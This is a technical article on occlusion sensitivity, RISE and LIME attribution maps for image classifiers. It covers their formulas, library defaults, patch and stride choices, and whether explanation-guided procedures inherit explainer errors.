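# Occlusion sensitivity and LIME for image classifiers: how they differ, and whether procedures guided by them inherit their weaknesses

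## What the two methods measure and what their output is used for

Occlusion sensitivity and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for finding which parts of an image led an image classifier to its answer. Both hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. Occlusion sensitivity hides one patch at a time and records how much the classifier's output changes. LIME hides several regions at once, in many random combinations, and fits a simple model to the results. Both methods produce a map of the image with a score for each region, which a person may look at or another program may take as input.

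An image classifier is a function from pixels to numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels goes in as about 150,000 values, and one number per class comes out. Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually have 1,000 classes. The number for the class under examination is the class score. It may be a logit, the unbounded number $S_c$ that the last layer computes for class $c$, or a probability, which a function called softmax derives from all the logits together:

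$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

The choice between logits and probabilities matters because a class's probability can rise when only the logits of the other classes fall. For that reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits to generate images that maximise a class score.

A classifier can give right answers for bad reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It labelled one husky photographed in snow as a wolf. Its accuracy would have been high on test photographs with the same pattern of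 snow, so finding the fault requires discovering that the snow produced the score.

Reading a classifier's weights is seldom a practical way to find out what its predictions depend on. A deep network has millions of weights, and a user who reaches the model through a web service gets only the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also argue that a black-box explainer, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, works on any classifier, including future ones, and lets a practitioner compare models of different kinds.

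### Hide, run again, compare

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 explanation methods, including occlusion and LIME, to the principle of simulating the removal of part of the input and measuring the effect. They liken this to Mill's method of difference in the philosophy of science, which looks for a cause by comparing cases with and without it. Their framework defines a method by how it removes part of the input, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises each part's influence.

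Suppose the husky photograph has five regions: the head, the body, the snow in front, the snow behind and a strip of trees. A mask records which regions to keep (1) and which to hide (0), so the mask (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) hides only the snow in front. The classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the hidden snow is replaced with other content, called the fill. The original versions of both methods used grey; alternatives include black, the mean colour, a blur and generated content. No fill is neutral for every classifier. Pale grey at the bottom of the husky photograph is itself a light background, so this classifier might well still label the photograph "wolf" with the snow hidden.

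The regions can be squares or superpixels. A superpixel is a connected group of similar pixels that a segmentation algorithm produces and the explainer treats as one unit. Occlusion normally uses squares, and a square at the edge of the husky's ear covers both ear and snow. LIME normally uses superpixels, whose borders tend to follow the edge of the ear.

Every masked copy of the photograph costs one forward pass, which is one run of the classifier on one image. Five regions allow only 32 masks, and a program could try them all. Fifty regions allow about $10^{15}$, so any method has to pick a small selection and summarise it. Write $f(z)$ for the "wolf" score of the photograph under mask $z$. Occlusion compares the whole image with the image that lacks region $i$ alone:

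$$a_i = f(\text{all regions}) - f(\text{all regions except } i)$$

If the score were 0.90 for the whole photograph and 0.40 with the front snow hidden (invented figures), the front snow would get 0.50. LIME instead draws random masks and looks for the weights that best reproduce the scores:

$$f(z) \approx w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

This weighted linear regression is the surrogate model, a simple approximation of the classifier that only has to hold for masked copies of one image. The weight $w_i$ is the score of region $i$. For the front snow, it measures what that region adds on average, including in copies where the head or the trees are missing too, whereas occlusion measures what the front snow adds when everything else is present. If each region contributed a fixed amount regardless of which others were present, an unrestricted fit would give exactly the occlusion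 values, but deep networks rarely behave this way.

In Covert and colleagues' classification, occlusion and LIME both explain the model's prediction and remove regions in much the same way, by substituting fixed values. They differ in how they summarize the effects, since occlusion removes each region individually and LIME fits an additive model. The choices of what to explain, how to remove regions and how to summarize the effects are independent, so occlusion can be run on superpixels and LIME on squares. Two published maps of the same image may therefore differ mainly because of the fill or the shape of the regions, not because one used occlusion and the other used LIME.

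Painting the scores back onto the photograph gives an attribution map, which shows how much each pixel or region of that image contributed to the class score. The explainer is the method that produced the map together with its settings, so occlusion with a small black square and occlusion with a large grey one count as two explainers. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) formally define an attribution as a list of contributions relative to a baseline input, which represents absence. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Maps of the husky made with a black fill and with a blur therefore measure slightly different things, and both can be correct.

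Maps of this kind cannot capture some model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so keeping or hiding superpixels cannot express it. LIME also draws its masks at random, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) warns that the variance of this sampling step can make such explanations represent the model imprecisely. Repeatability here means how closely explanations of the same image and model agree when only the random seed changes. Occlusion with a fixed fill has no random step, so it repeats exactly, but its maps can still be wrong.

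### Origins and gradient-based relatives

Occlusion sensitivity comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They wanted to know whether a classifier locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings, so they slid a grey square over the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. They concluded that their model does localise objects. However, they showed only three photographs in support, which is little evidence for a classifier with 1,000 classes, and the husky classifier would have failed the same test. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME three years later as a general method for text as well as images.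 In their image example, Google's Inception network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", and LIME picked out the fretboard.

Experiments usually compare the two methods with ones that need the classifier's gradients, and therefore access to its internals. Gradient saliency (Simonyan and colleagues) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so large values mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, then adds them up into a coarse heat map. Integrated gradients (Sundararajan and colleagues) accumulates the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the image, so the attributions add up to the difference between the class scores of the image and the baseline.

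### Faithful maps and convincing maps

Faithfulness is how well an attribution map reflects what the classifier uses. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines the ideal map as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. For the husky photograph, a faithful map marks the snow. A map that marked the animal's eyes and muzzle would look more sensible but would be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which concerns language models, calls looking convincing "plausibility" and warns against confusing it with faithfulness. The same distinction applies to images.

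Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion maps as the reference and computed their rank correlation with maps from other methods. Over 2,510 images, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a sharpened variant of gradient saliency. They interpreted this as evidence that Grad-CAM is more faithful. But the comparison assumes that the occlusion maps are correct, and even 0.254 is weak agreement.

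More recent studies mostly test maps by deletion. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring regions step by step and measures the classifier's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the map is good. This again hides regions behind a fill, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists the fill, the size of the regions and the choice of class among the settings that affect the result. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its measurements over black, mean-colour and blurred fills, which reduces the dependence on any one fill but doesn't remove it. Sundararajan and colleagues had already reported that no empirical test they could think of separated three sources of error: artefacts of altering the image, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving explainer. For example, if the "wolf" score drops when a black square covers the trees, the classifier may be using the trees, or the score may have dropped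 because the training images contained no black squares.

### Maps that people read and maps that programs read

In most of the early work, the explanations were meant for people. Ribeiro and colleagues showed predictions of the husky classifier to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before they saw explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. In a larger study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), 320 lay users and 11 experts judged whether individual predictions were correct. Attribution maps helped them no more than a display of three similar images did, and on the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. The two results are compatible because spotting one gross fault that recurs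 across pictures is easier than judging a single borderline prediction.

A person who sees a bright spot in an empty corner of the sky can dismiss it using knowledge that isn't in the map, but a program that takes the highest-scoring 5% of pixels will include the spot unless somebody has written a rule against it. Simonyan and colleagues built such a program in 2013. It took the pixels above the 95% quantile of the saliency map as samples of the object and those below the 30% quantile as samples of the background, and a colour-segmentation algorithm used these samples to outline the object. They added the segmentation to compensate for a weakness they expected in the map, which was that it would mark only the most distinctive part of an object.

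An explanation-guided procedure is one that uses an attribution map to decide what to remove, change, test or train on. One kind removes a suspicious patch from the image. In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) worked with classifiers that carry a planted trigger, a small pattern that makes the classifier assign an image to a class the attacker chose. They drew a rectangle around the salient part of the map and restored the original pixels inside it. They had those pixels because they had added the trigger themselves, but a defender would not have them and would have to invent the missing content.

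Other procedures use the map to choose where to alter a test image. *XMutant* (2025) describes a tool that computes an explanation, picks an element of the input near a high-scoring area and changes it to try to make the system fail. On the husky photograph, such a tool would alter the snow if the map were faithful, or the muzzle if the map were merely plausible.

Guidance can also enter training, as a penalty on a model that relies on the background. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) gives the general form of the penalty:

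$$\mathcal{L} = d(\Phi_y(x), M(x))$$

Here $\Phi_y(x)$ is the attribution map of image $x$ for class $y$, $M(x)$ marks the region where the attribution should fall, and $d$ measures the mismatch. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses human-drawn boxes around the objects as $M(x)$ and adds the penalty to the ordinary classification loss. With a box around the husky, any attribution on the snow raises the loss. But if the model uses the snow and the explainer assigns little attribution to it, the penalty stays low and the model can keep using the snow.

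That last case is an example of inheritance, in which an error in the map becomes an error in the final result. This need not happen every time. A rectangle around a trigger can be in the right place even if the scores inside it are badly out of order. In training, where a program may compute thousands of maps, random errors such as LIME's sampling noise could partly cancel, while a systematic error, such as one caused by a grey fill that resembles snow, would push the model in the same direction at every step. Whether a given procedure inherits its explainer's weaknesses therefore has to be tested by experiment. The direct test is an explainer swap, which changes only the explainer and measures the change in the final result, whether that is triggers removed, failures found, or accuracy on wolves without snow. A swap between occlusion and LIME reveals only the errors that the two do not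 share, so if both use the same grey fill, it will not reveal an error caused by that fill.

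## Computing an occlusion map

To compute an occlusion map, the user chooses the size of the patch, the distance the patch moves between positions (the stride), the fill, and the class score to record. The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image $x$ and record the class score $f(x)$.
2. Put the patch in the top left corner, replace the pixels under it with the fill, and run the classifier again.
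3. Subtract the new score from $f(x)$. The difference is the drop for that position.
4. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, row by row, until the patches have covered the image.
5. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the patches that covered it.

In symbols, let the mask $m_k$ be 0 under the patch at position $k$ and 1 elsewhere, and let $r$ be an image made of the fill. The masked copy is

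$$x_k = m_k \odot x + (1 - m_k) \odot r$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $K(u)$ is the set of positions at which the patch covers pixel $u$, the value of the map at that pixel is

$$A(u) = \frac{1}{|K(u)|} \sum_{k \in K(u)} \left[ f(x) - f(x_k) \right]$$

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, covered part of a freight car in a photograph with a grey patch of 29 by 29 pixels. The probability of "freight car" fell from 0.832 to 0.391, a drop of 0.441 for that position.

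Implementations differ in the last step. Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, averages overlapping drops as above. Agarwal and Nguyen instead assigned each drop to the pixel at the centre of the patch and interpolated between the centres. Averaging produces a blurrier map. If a single pixel decided the whole score, an unrealistic case, then with 32-pixel patches and a stride of 1, the centre method would show a flat square 32 pixels wide around that pixel, while averaging would show a pyramid 63 pixels wide. The pseudocode in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) sums the drops without averaging them, so with a sliding patch, pixels near the border get lower totals simply because fewer patches cover them.

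The image border needs care. Captum starts with a full patch in the corner and may cut off the last patch in each row. A cut-off patch hides fewer pixels, so the score tends to drop less. Selvaraju and colleagues padded the image with zeros to make the map the same size as the photograph.

### Counting the forward passes

Along one side of an image of width $W$, a patch of width $w$ with stride $s$ has

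$$n = \left\lceil \frac{W - w}{s} \right\rceil + 1$$

positions, which is the rule in Captum's source code. For a 224 by 224 image, a 32-pixel patch and a stride of 16, this gives 192/16 + 1 = 13 positions per side, so 13 × 13 = 169 positions in all. With the pass for the original image, the total is 170 forward passes. At a stride of 8 there are 25 × 25 = 625 positions and 626 passes. Halving the stride therefore costs nearly four times as much. A stride of 1, which Captum uses if the user doesn't set one, would need 37,249 positions. Libraries can send several masked copies through the classifier in one batch, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of copies.

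There is no standard setting. The table below compares the defaults of four libraries: DEEL's explanation toolkit, an older version of the medical-imaging library MONAI, XAITK's *SlidingWindow* and MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity*. It also includes two published examples, one from Agarwal and Nguyen and one from the PyTorch tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum*. The last column applies the formula above to a 224 by 224 image, so its values will be slightly off for a library that treats the border differently.

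| Setting | Patch (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEEL, default | 3 | 3 | 5,625 |
| MONAI, default | 15 | 1 | 44,100 |
| Agarwal and Nguyen | 29 | 3 | 4,356 |
| PyTorch, example | 45 | 9 | 441 |
| MathWorks, default | 45 (20% of the width) | 22 (10%) | 100 |
| XAITK, default | 50 | 20 | 100 |

Two people who report "the occlusion map" of the same image, each using their library's default settings, may thus have used patches whose areas differ by a factor of more than 200.

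A third dimension further increases the number of passes. In *Explainability in mulimodal deep transformation models for stroke outcome prediction*, Herzog, Brändli and colleagues (2025) applied occlusion to brain scans of 128 by 128 by 28 points from 407 patients. Their block measured 18 by 18 by 4 points and moved in steps of 10, 10 and 3, giving 12 × 12 × 9 = 1,296 positions. They averaged the maps of five networks, so each patient required about 6,500 passes.

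### Patch size and stride

The patch should be large enough to change the object's appearance, as PyTorch's tutorial advises. A 3-pixel patch on the husky's eye leaves the eye recognisable, so the score barely drops even if the classifier relies on eyes. Maps made with patches that are too small tend to have tiny values throughout, with isolated specks instead of larger areas. One extra forward pass, on an image made entirely of fill, helps diagnose the problem. If that image scores near zero but no single patch lowers the original image's score by more than 0.01, the patches are probably too small, or the image contains the same evidence in more than one place.

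A patch that is too large hides too much at once. A 90-pixel patch covers 16% of the image and could hide both the husky's head and the snow beside it. The score may drop sharply, but the drop can't be divided between the two, and the map shows a broad plateau over both. Selvaraju and colleagues compared patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a tiger cat and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They were judging how the map looked on one image, so 35 pixels is a reasonable starting point for display, but the comparison doesn't show that 35-pixel maps are more faithful. The right size also depends on how large the object is in the photograph. Computing the map at two or three sizes is safer than relying on any fixed size, because a region that stands out at 16, 32 and 64 pixels is unlikely to do so because of the patch size.

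Stride also matters, because if it equals the patch width, the patches form a grid and a feature may lie across one of the grid lines. Suppose the husky's muzzle is 16 pixels wide and a line runs down the middle of it. Each of the two neighbouring patches hides half the muzzle, the classifier recognises the other half, and both drops are small. Moving the grid sideways by half a patch would make the muzzle show up on the map. So a feature that appears or disappears when the grid shifts by a few pixels is a sign of this fault.

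Overlapping patches prevent it up to a certain size. In each direction, a feature is sure to fit completely under at least one patch if it is no wider than

$$w - s + 1$$

pixels. For a 32-pixel patch, this limit is 1 pixel at a stride of 32, 17 pixels at a stride of 16 and 25 pixels at a stride of 8. This is the main thing the additional 456 passes buy when the stride goes from 16 to 8. They don't buy much sharpness, because the patch width still determines the blur.

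Averaging can hide the feature again. At a stride of 16, most pixels fall under four patches. In an invented example, one patch covers the whole muzzle and causes a drop of 0.40, two cover half of it and cause drops of 0.05 each, and the fourth covers too little to have an effect. The pixel they share gets an average of only 0.125, so it is worth saving the individual drops as well as the averaged map.

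XAITK also warns that a stride that does not divide the patch width covers pixels unevenly. With its default 50-pixel window and stride of 20, two windows cover some columns and three cover others. If the program adds up the drops, this unevenness produces regular stripes that have nothing to do with the classifier. Averaging the drops mostly removes the stripes.

### Probability or logit

The original occlusion experiment recorded probabilities, and MathWorks advises the same for classifiers. For a nearly certain classifier, the choice between probability and logit changes the map considerably. The following invented figures are for a classifier with two classes, wolf and husky:

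| Region hidden | Wolf logit | Husky logit | Drop in wolf logit | Wolf probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | – | 0.99995 | – |
| Front snow | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| Trees | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| Snow behind | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.9820 | 0.0179 |

On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the probability map would be blank. If the program stretches the colours to fit the data, the front snow looks 23 times as important as the trees, compared with 2.5 times in the logit map. The maps also rank the regions differently, since hiding the snow behind the animal lowers the wolf probability most but leaves the wolf logit unchanged, because it only raises the husky logit.

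The compression comes from the softmax function. With two classes, the slope of the probability with respect to the difference between the logits is $P(1 - P)$, a factor that Herzog and colleagues derive for the gradients in their version of Grad-CAM. The slope is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ and about 0.00005 at $P = 0.99995$, where the same small change in that difference therefore moves the probability about 5,000 times less than at $P = 0.5$.

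Both scores are valid. The probability measures how much a region matters to a class relative to the other classes, while the logit measures how much it matters to that class on its own. A useful compromise is the log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which takes the other classes into account without compressing changes when $P$ is near 0 or 1. In the table, the drops in log-odds would be 5, 2 and 6.

Another option is the relative drop. The pseudocode in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* records $1 - f(x_k)/f(x)$, so falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and from 0.1 to 0.05 both count as 0.5. Dividing by $f(x)$ only rescales the map within one image, but across images it gives weak and strong predictions equal weight, which the user may not want. The pseudocode then divides the map by its sum, which discards information a guided procedure could use, because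 a map whose largest drop is 0.0003 then looks as strong as one whose largest drop is 0.5.

An occlusion map can also record the activity of an internal feature instead of a class score. Zeiler and Fergus also tracked one feature map in the network's fifth layer while they moved the grey square. In a photograph of a car, the feature map responded most to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. An occlusion map of an internal feature is therefore a poor substitute for an occlusion map of the classifier's decision.

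### Negative drops

A drop is negative when hiding a region raises the class score. The simplest explanation is that the hidden region was evidence for another class. MathWorks' tutorial *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* shows this with a photograph of Laika, a cross between a poodle and a cocker spaniel. GoogLeNet, which has no class for such a cross, gave probabilities of 0.23 for "miniature poodle", 0.17 for "toy poodle" and 0.11 for "Tibetan terrier". In the map for "miniature poodle", the dog's back was positive and the mouth negative. In the map for "Tibetan terrier", the mouth was positive. The tutorial predicted that photographs dominated by Laika's face would be classified as "Tibetan terrier", and a second photograph was, with a probability of 0.57. This is a better test than most occlusion maps get, because it used the map to predict the classifier's behaviour on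 a new image, though it was only one image of the same dog.

With probabilities, covering a region can produce a negative drop for "miniature poodle" simply by weakening the evidence for "Tibetan terrier". A negative drop in the logit is therefore stronger evidence that the region counts against the class. A negative drop can also occur because the fill itself resembles the class, as pale grey resembles snow.

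A program that reads the map needs a rule for negative values. Taking absolute values would treat Laika's mouth as support for "miniature poodle", and a program looking for regions to remove might then delete it and make the wrong label more likely. Setting negative values to zero avoids that error but discards the evidence for competing classes.

### Feature ablation

Feature ablation replaces the sliding patch with fixed groups of pixels and hides one group at a time. In Captum's *Feature Ablation*, the user supplies a grid of integers the same size as the image, and pixels with the same integer form a group. The documentation's example divides a 4 by 4 input into four squares, so it requires four masked copies. Every pixel in a group receives the drop in score caused by hiding that group. Without a grid, the function hides each number in the input separately, which would take 150,528 nearly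 useless passes for a 224 by 224 colour image.

The groups may be squares, superpixels or whole objects. Captum's *Multimodal Image Segment Attribution*, a tutorial on language models that accept images, offers a uniform grid or segments from SAM-2, a model that outlines objects. Fifty segments require 51 passes, compared with 170 for the sliding patch at a stride of 16.

The drawback is that the map depends on the segmentation. Groups don't overlap, so if a boundary splits the muzzle, no other group will cover it whole. Groups also differ in size, and hiding a large stretch of snow may lower the score more than hiding a small one just because it removes more of the picture. Anyone who ranks the groups should check whether the ranking follows their area.

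### Averaging over random masks: RISE

Sliding patches and feature ablation both hide one region while everything else stays visible. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced, hides about half the image at random, thousands of times. The value of a pixel is the average class score over the masks that keep it:

$$R(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x \odot M) \mid M(u) = 1 \right] \approx \frac{1}{qN} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

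Here $M$ is a random mask, $N$ is the number of masks and $q$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask sets hidden pixels to zero. In Covert and colleagues' classification, RISE and occlusion remove regions and use the prediction in the same way, and differ only in how they summarize the results.

Petsiuk and colleagues made each mask from a coarse grid of 7 by 7 cells. They kept each cell with probability 1/2, enlarged the grid smoothly until it was slightly larger than the image, and cropped it at a random offset. Each cell is about 32 pixels wide, but the random offset shifts the cell boundaries between masks so that they don't keep splitting the same feature. Masking every pixel independently would leave far too many possible masks to sample and would produce a fine speckle, to which classifiers can react erratically.

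A small example shows how RISE values differ from drops. Divide the husky photograph into the front snow and the rest, and suppose the "wolf" score is 0.90 with both visible, 0.80 with only the snow, 0.40 with only the rest and 0.10 with neither. Occlusion gives the snow 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 and the rest 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. RISE gives the snow (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85 and the rest (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65. The 0.65 does not make the rest important, because the average over all four masks is already 0.55. For masks that either keep or hide a pixel completely, subtracting this overall average $\bar{f}$ turns the RISE value into a drop:

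$$R(u) - \bar{f} = (1 - q)\left( \bar{f}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{f}_{\text{hidden}} \right)$$

The two terms in brackets are the average scores with pixel $u$ kept and with it hidden. RISE therefore ranks pixels by how much hiding them lowers the score, averaged over many random surroundings. A program that applies a fixed threshold to the map should subtract the average first, because otherwise even irrelevant pixels have high values whenever the classifier is confident.

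RISE needs many masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some maps still contained background noise. One source of the noise is that random masks don't keep every cell equally often. With 4,000 masks that keep each cell half the time, a cell is kept in 2,000 of them, give or take about 32, and a cell kept more often gets a higher total. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks that actually kept it, instead of the expected number $qN$, removes this part of the error. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) lists the thousands of passes per slide as a main practical constraint on RISE in pathology, where a single slide can have billions of pixels.

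Petsiuk and colleagues reported that RISE scored better than a sliding patch on ImageNet with ResNet50. They used the deletion test and its reverse, the insertion test, which adds the most important pixels first to a blurred image. Both are scored by the area under the curve of the class probability, where lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion. The sliding patch scored 0.142 on deletion and 0.662 on insertion, and RISE scored 0.108 and 0.727. But RISE used 8,000 masks, while the patch was 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, which gave only 441 positions. They reported no other patch size, so the comparison shows that RISE beats one coarse occlusion map, but not how a smaller patch would have scored with a similar amount of computation.

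*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid. Because RISE needs no access to the network's internals, the study attributes any advantage of an architecture-specific explainer over RISE to that explainer's fit with the network. This inference requires the RISE map to be good. If 4,000 masks are too few for a network, or if filling the masked areas with zeros distorts its output, the other explainer can outperform RISE without fitting the network especially well.

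## Computing a LIME explanation

The scores in a LIME map are the coefficients of a regression on randomly masked copies of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues released a Python package for the method, also called LIME. The defaults below come from its image explainer unless another library is named.

### From superpixels to coefficients

A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels. The default algorithm produced about 60 per photograph in the experiments in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The program then draws $n$ random masks, in which each superpixel independently has a 50% chance of staying visible. It fills each hidden superpixel, by default with that superpixel's mean colour. The first mask always keeps every superpixel visible, so the unaltered photograph is one of the samples. The default is $n = 1{,}000$, which requires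 1,000 forward passes.

Some masked copies resemble the photograph more than others, and the regression is meant to describe the classifier near the photograph. Each copy therefore gets a weight. The code measures the cosine distance between the mask $z$ and the mask that keeps everything. If $z$ hides $s$ of the $d$ superpixels, that distance is

$$D(z) = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{s}{d}}$$

and a function called the kernel turns it into a weight:

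$$\pi(z) = \exp\left( -\frac{D(z)^2}{2\nu^2} \right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$, which the code calls *kernel_width*, is 0.25. The formula uses only the number of superpixels a mask hides, so a mask that hides ten superpixels of sky gets the same weight as one that hides the ten superpixels that make up the husky.

The last computation is the regression itself. It looks for the intercept $w_0$ and the coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_d$ that minimise

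$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i) \Big( f(z_i) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j^2$$

where $f(z_i)$ is the class score under mask $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that mask keeps superpixel $j$. The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. Its strength $\lambda$ is 1. With 1,000 samples and 50 superpixels this shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%, so Garreau and Mardaoui could reasonably leave the penalty out of their theory. By default, the display function highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

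For the two-region husky photograph from the previous section, the "wolf" score was 0.90 with everything visible, 0.80 with only the front snow, 0.40 with only the rest, and 0.10 with neither. If all four masks count equally and there is no penalty, the regression gives the snow a coefficient of 0.60, the rest 0.20, and an intercept of 0.15. For the full photograph, the surrogate model predicts 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.95, slightly more than the true 0.90. It can't match all four scores because it adds a fixed amount for each visible region, whereas the snow raises the classifier's score by 0.70 when it is alone and by 0.50 when the rest is already visible.

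Some of the package's arguments are easy to misread. Unless the user sets *top_labels* to None, the code ignores the requested classes and explains the five with the highest probabilities, so a class ranked sixth gets no explanation. The extra classes add little computation because all five regressions use the same forward passes. The *num_features* argument limits how many superpixels enter the regression. At six or fewer, the code switches to forward selection, which adds superpixels one at a time and fits a model with only those. To see the top five regions of the full regression, a user should leave *num_features* at its default of 100,000 and ask the display function for five.

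Other libraries run the same algorithm with very different default settings. DIANNA's *lime_image*, a wrapper around the package, uses 5,000 samples and a bandwidth of 25, which is a hundred times the original bandwidth. With the cosine distance, a mask that hides half the superpixels then gets a weight of 0.9999, so the weighting has almost no effect. DEEL uses 150 samples, a Euclidean distance with a bandwidth of 45, and a ridge penalty of 2. A paper that reports "LIME with default settings" should therefore name the library and its version.

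### What the coefficients converge to

Different random masks give different coefficients, but the differences shrink as $n$ grows. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that without the ridge penalty the coefficients approach a fixed limit. For a class score bounded by $M$, they lie within $\epsilon$ of the limit with probability at least $1 - \eta$ once $n$ exceeds a constant times

$$\max(M, M^2)\, \epsilon^{-2}\, d^7\, e^{4/\nu^2} \log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

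For 50 superpixels and the default bandwidth, the factor $d^7 e^{4/\nu^2}$ alone is about $5 \times 10^{39}$. So the theorem establishes that a limit exists, but users can't use it to determine whether 1,000 samples are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that their bound is poor when $d$ is large or $\nu$ is small. Experiments are needed to measure how much the coefficients vary between seeds in practice.

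The more useful part of their result is a formula for the limit:

$$\beta_j = \frac{1}{c} \Big( \sigma_1\, \mathbb{E}[\pi f] + \sigma_2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + \sigma_3 \sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f] \Big)$$

The averages run over all possible masks, and the constants $c$, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ depend only on $d$ and $\nu$. The formula is hard to read in general, but it becomes simple when the bandwidth is so large that all masks count equally:

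$$\beta_j = 2 \left( \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f] \right) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

This is the average class score with superpixel $j$ visible minus the average with it hidden. If RISE uses the same superpixels and fair coins, its value for superpixel $j$ minus the overall average is exactly half this difference. In the limit of many samples, wide-kernel LIME and RISE would therefore rank the superpixels identically. With a finite sample, the regression still helps because it corrects for chance imbalances, such as the front snow being visible slightly more often in masks that also keep the head.

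Both formulas are linear in $f$. If a classifier averages the outputs of five networks, and the segmentation and fill are the same throughout, its LIME explanation is the average of the five networks' explanations, apart from sampling noise and the small effect of the penalty.

To see whether the limit makes sense, Garreau and Mardaoui applied it to models simple enough for the right answer to be obvious. One was a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill, a shape inside a single superpixel gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and all others 0. If the shape extends over $p$ superpixels, each of them gets about

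$$\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}$$

when the bandwidth is large. The reason is that keeping one piece helps only if the other $p - 1$ coins also came up "keep". Five runs of LIME on a handwritten digit, with 1,000 samples each, agreed with the theory.

Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as an even division of the importance among the relevant superpixels, which is accurate for two pieces, whose coefficients are 1/2 each. But five pieces get 1/16 each, or 5/16 in total, so most of the importance is missing from the map. The loss doesn't depend on how much of the shape each piece contains, so a few pixels across a superpixel boundary are enough to halve the coefficient.

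The other test case was a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_u \lambda_u x_u$. Here the limit is

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u \left( x_u - r_u \right)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, $x$ is the image and $r$ the fill. The bandwidth has dropped out. Each superpixel gets exactly its occlusion value. A superpixel that already looks like the fill gets zero however large its weights are.

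The linear case also leads to integrated gradients. A deep network isn't linear, but it has an average gradient along the path between the image and the fully filled image. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced the network with the linear model that has this average gradient. The formula above then becomes

$$\beta_j \approx \sum_{u \in J_j} \left( x_u - r_u \right) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big( (1-\alpha)x + \alpha r \big)}{\partial x_u}\, d\alpha$$

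which is the sum of the integrated gradients over the superpixel, with the fill as the baseline.

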